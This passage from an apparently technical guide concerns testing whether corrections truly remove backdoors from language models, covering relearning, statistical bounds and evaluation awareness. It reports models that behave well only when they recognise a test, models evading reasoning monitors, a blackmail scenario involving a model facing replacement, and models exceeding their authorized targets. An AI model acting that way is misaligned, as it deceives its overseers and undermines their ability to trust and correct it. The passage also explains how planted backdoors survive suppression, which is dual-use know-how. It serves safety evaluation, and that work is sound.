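Here $g_{\text{triggered}}$ is the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the correction, and $g_{\text{expected}}$ is the share expected from a model without the backdoor. In the example, the result is $1-30/70$, or 57%, so the correction removed only 43% of the backdoor's effect.

Judged by attack success rate, subtracting a backdoor vector seemed to remove 95% of the backdoor's effect in Llama 2 and 75% in Qwen2.5, but by the new measure it removed only 46% and 28%. Attack success rate was also misleading about where to intervene. By that measure, the best layer in Llama 2 was layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers there were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which is the planted sentence with two words missing. Intervening at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers and less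 than half as many refusals.

The new measure depends on a judge model. The researcher labeled 280 answers by hand and, after reviewing the disagreements, estimated the judge's accuracy at 95.4%, close to their own 96.1%. The expected share of good answers has to come from an undamaged model. If a correction has damaged the model so badly that only 30% of its answers are good with or without the trigger, using its own answers without the trigger as the baseline would give a score of zero and hide the damage.

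Tests of sycophancy can have the same problem. A model that no longer says "You're absolutely right" may still abandon its correct answer, so the developer should check the model's final answer.

### Changing the trigger and the task

A model corrected to ignore one version of a trigger can still respond to others. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tests for this in image classifiers by letting the attacker adjust the trigger for each image after the defense has been applied. It reports that its own defense kept the attack success rate below 50% in half of the scenarios, so the rate was 50% or higher in the other half. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also fool unpoisoned classifiers, so a test like this needs an unpoisoned model as a control.

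The developer can test variants of the trigger by translating it, removing words from it, or putting it in a document that the model retrieves. The developer still needs to test the exact trigger. Anthropic warned in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training can teach a model to ignore imitations of its trigger, in which case good behavior on the variants would not show that the unwanted behavior is gone.

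Step 3 matters even for behaviors with no planted trigger because, as Dubiński and colleagues describe, misalignment that has disappeared from chat can still appear in responses to coding prompts and in agentic tasks. If the corrective examples cover medical and legal advice, for instance, the final test could use essay feedback and a task in which an agent reviews a colleague's code.

### Further training on harmless data

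People who download a model often fine-tune it, and this can accidentally undo a correction. In an example from *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical papers recovered some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same tendency and points to syntax as a hidden cause. The harmless data in step 4 should therefore include both unrelated text and examples with the same form as the bad ones, such as requests for feedback if the model used to flatter.

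*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, concludes that current methods often suppress knowledge without erasing it. It cites an experiment in which optimized strings of text recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge without access to the weights.

The benign data should also include whatever would naturally reverse the correction, as training on normal speech did after pirate-style training.

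### Retraining on the behavior

In step 5, the developer trains the model on a few examples of the unwanted behavior and measures how quickly the behavior returns. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) gives possible sizes for both training tests. It reports attempts to bring back toxic language by fine-tuning on ten toxic examples or on 1,000 acceptable ones.

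Unlearned knowledge usually returns quickly with retraining. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that most methods reduced accuracy on the unlearned material to below 40%, where guessing would give about 35%. Retraining on examples that were only similar to the forgotten ones raised accuracy above 45% after one epoch (a single pass through the examples) and to around 50% after five. With the method the paper introduces, accuracy stayed below 40%.

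In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after unlearning with RMU and 30 points after unlearning with an adaptive version of RMU. Some other models recovered little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general behavior. A developer who looked only at the retraining results would have ranked these broken models as the most secure.

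Fast relearning doesn't always mean that something was left behind, because a model can also learn a simple behavior quickly for the first time. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) shows how much it matters to compare against a control. The paper studied backdoors in downloadable LoRA matrices, known as adapters. A simple projection removed the backdoor's main direction from an adapter in under five seconds and cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero. Finding that direction didn't require the trigger, since comparing prompts with and without a polite ending such as "thank you" gave nearly the same direction.

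They then fine-tuned the corrected model on five poisoned examples:

| Model before retraining | Attack success after one epoch (%) | After two epochs (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Backdoored, then corrected by projection | 100 | 100 |
| Never backdoored | 0 | 100 |

The difference between the two models was as large as it could be after one epoch and had vanished after two. A developer who tested only after the second epoch could not have told whether the correction had worked. Retraining has to stop before the control learns the behavior, so it is best to measure both models every few steps and compare the curves.

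The design of a LoRA helps explain the quick return. Its matrix $A$ reads the input and its matrix $B$ writes the result. The projection removed a direction $u$ from $B$ but left $A$ alone, so $A$ still responded to the trigger. During retraining, the gradient along the removed direction is

$$u^\top\nabla_{B}L=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top g)\,(Az)^\top\big]$$

where $z$ is the input to the layer on a triggered prompt, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and $\beta$ is the LoRA's scaling factor. As long as $Az$ still carries information about the trigger, training can start rebuilding what the projection removed. A new LoRA would also receive a gradient, so the formula alone doesn't prove that the old one will relearn faster. The training loss is better evidence, because in the first epoch it was 0.399 for the corrected adapter and 2.270 for a new one.

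Fu and Gao found that most other methods of editing the adapter's weights failed in the same way, with attack success of 92% to 100% after one epoch. Their own method removes six directions from both matrices and replaces them with directions from a harmless adapter. In their larger test, which used 50 prompts and three random seeds, attack success stayed at zero after one epoch and reached about 43% after two. This is better than the never-backdoored model, so the harmless directions seem to give some protection as well as removing traces. The models in that comparison were very small, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

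*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on a model that reads both images and text. Fifty poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate after two older defenses, while the rate rose much more slowly after the paper's own defense. The test compared the defenses with one another and with an undefended model but had no clean control, so it isn't clear how close the new defense came to removing the backdoor completely.

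Other researchers have used a model retrained without the forget set as the control. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the models first unlearned a tenth of the data and then trained on a tenth of what they had unlearned. The control remained poor at reproducing the forgotten answers. A version of NPO with a different kind of weight update stayed close to the control, so unlearned knowledge doesn't always come back quickly. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the proposed method resisted relearning better than several common ones, but not as well as retraining from scratch.

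Retraining on the entire forget set is a harsher test, and *BLADE* (2026) reports that one epoch of it hurt both of the strongest methods in its comparison. A clean model might also learn much of the material from that many examples, which is another reason to use fewer.

Most of these experiments tested facts or fixed responses. A developer correcting sycophancy has little published data on normal relearning speed, so the control matters even more in that case.

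### Tests for damage

*TARE* (2026), a study of image classifiers, excluded 48 runs of one defense because attack success was low only after the defense had destroyed the model. In its title, the paper recommends looking at a "never-poisoned twin" before judging how much a defense harms a model. If the defense harms the twin just as much, the damage comes from the method and not from removing the backdoor.

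Average scores can hide damage that affects only one kind of task. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) therefore measures how well a corrected image classifier does on each class. The equivalent for a language model is to report results by subject and type of request. This would help catch losses like those in the CLEANSLATE experiments, which general benchmarks can miss.

Over-refusal should be tested separately because a model can easily avoid many unwanted behaviors by refusing to answer. A developer can ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and compare the model's refusal rate with the control's.

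### What a zero result shows

Suppose that a corrected model passes $n$ trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95% upper bound on $p$, set that chance to 5% and solve:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Seeing no failures in 100 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and seeing none in 3,000 is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 1 in 20.

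In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported how often models went beyond their authorized target when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. If the test had 100 trials, GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be 3%, and if it had 1,000 trials, 0.3%. Either rate would be a huge improvement on 48% but would still matter in a product with many millions of users.

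The bound is much less useful for a rare trigger. Suppose a backdoor always works, but its trigger appears in only one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts. A developer who tests 3,000 ordinary prompts has a 97% chance of seeing no failures. The resulting bound of 0.1% would be correct, since the overall failure rate is 0.001%, but the backdoor would still be intact. A service that handled 100 million prompts a day would produce about 1,000 failures daily.

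The same calculation can be done for triggered prompts alone. If a share $q$ of prompts contain the trigger and the model fails on a share $a$ of those, the overall failure rate is $qa$, so the test shows only that

$$a\le\frac{3}{nq}=\frac{3}{3{,}000\times 0.00001}=100$$

A share can't exceed 1, so the test gives no information about how often the trigger works. To bring this bound down to 10%, the developer would need 3 million clean ordinary prompts, but 30 clean triggered prompts would be enough if the developer knew the trigger.

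The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the developer cares about, so running more trials doesn't help with conditions the test leaves out. If an attacker's password never appears in the test prompts, the result would be the same even if the password triggered the backdoor every time. Sampling one prompt 3,000 times bounds the failure rate for that prompt only, and testing a model on 3,000 chat questions reveals little about how it would behave as an agent that can delete files. The bound also no longer applies after further training, because training changes the model.

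OpenAI acknowledged this kind of limit in a September 9 update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a few days after the model's release. The company said that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests resembles one of Anthropic's sleeper agents, with signs of real use as the trigger for the unwanted behavior. Running more trials won't reveal the problem if the model recognizes them all as tests.

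According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe but said its tests needed to be more realistic.

By September 2026, evaluation awareness had begun to undermine the tests. Transformer, an online publication about AI, reported that references to being tested were much more common in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo Research independently tested Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

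OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as awareness grows. That is plausible, although awareness doesn't prove that a model would act differently in real use.

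A developer can build tests from real conversations and agent tasks, then check whether the behavior changes as the tests become more realistic. If failures become more common in the realistic versions, the correction has probably taught the model to behave well when a situation looks like a test. Monitoring after release also helps because it covers actual use, where the behavior matters most.

### Looking inside the model

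A model doesn't have to write down that it suspects a test, so some researchers look for the suspicion in its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. One turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training minimizes

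$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h-R(V(h))\big\|^2$$

where $V$ writes the description and $R$ reconstructs the activation. A description has to carry a good deal of the information in $h$ for the reconstruction to succeed, but this objective doesn't require every statement in it to be true.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. It declined and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

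Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measurement changed when it should. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This method flagged test transcripts more often than transcripts of real use, and rewriting the test scenarios to be more realistic reduced the number of flags. It flagged only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

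The descriptions can also help find a cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. In a separate audit of a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool could find the root cause even without access to the training data.

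But the descriptions contain many false statements. The description of a passage about Korean historical records, for example, referred to a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. They recommend using the tool to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

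A developer could compare the tool's descriptions on triggered prompts before and after correcting the model. If the planted response still appears after the correction, the developer would have reason to suspect suppression and run more relearning tests. This wouldn't be proof, because activity associated with a trigger doesn't always cause the behavior, as Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon. If the response no longer appears, that would be only weak evidence that the behavior is gone, since the tool may miss things.

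Such tools are becoming more important because written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now uses tools that translate activity into text as part of its production monitoring, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.
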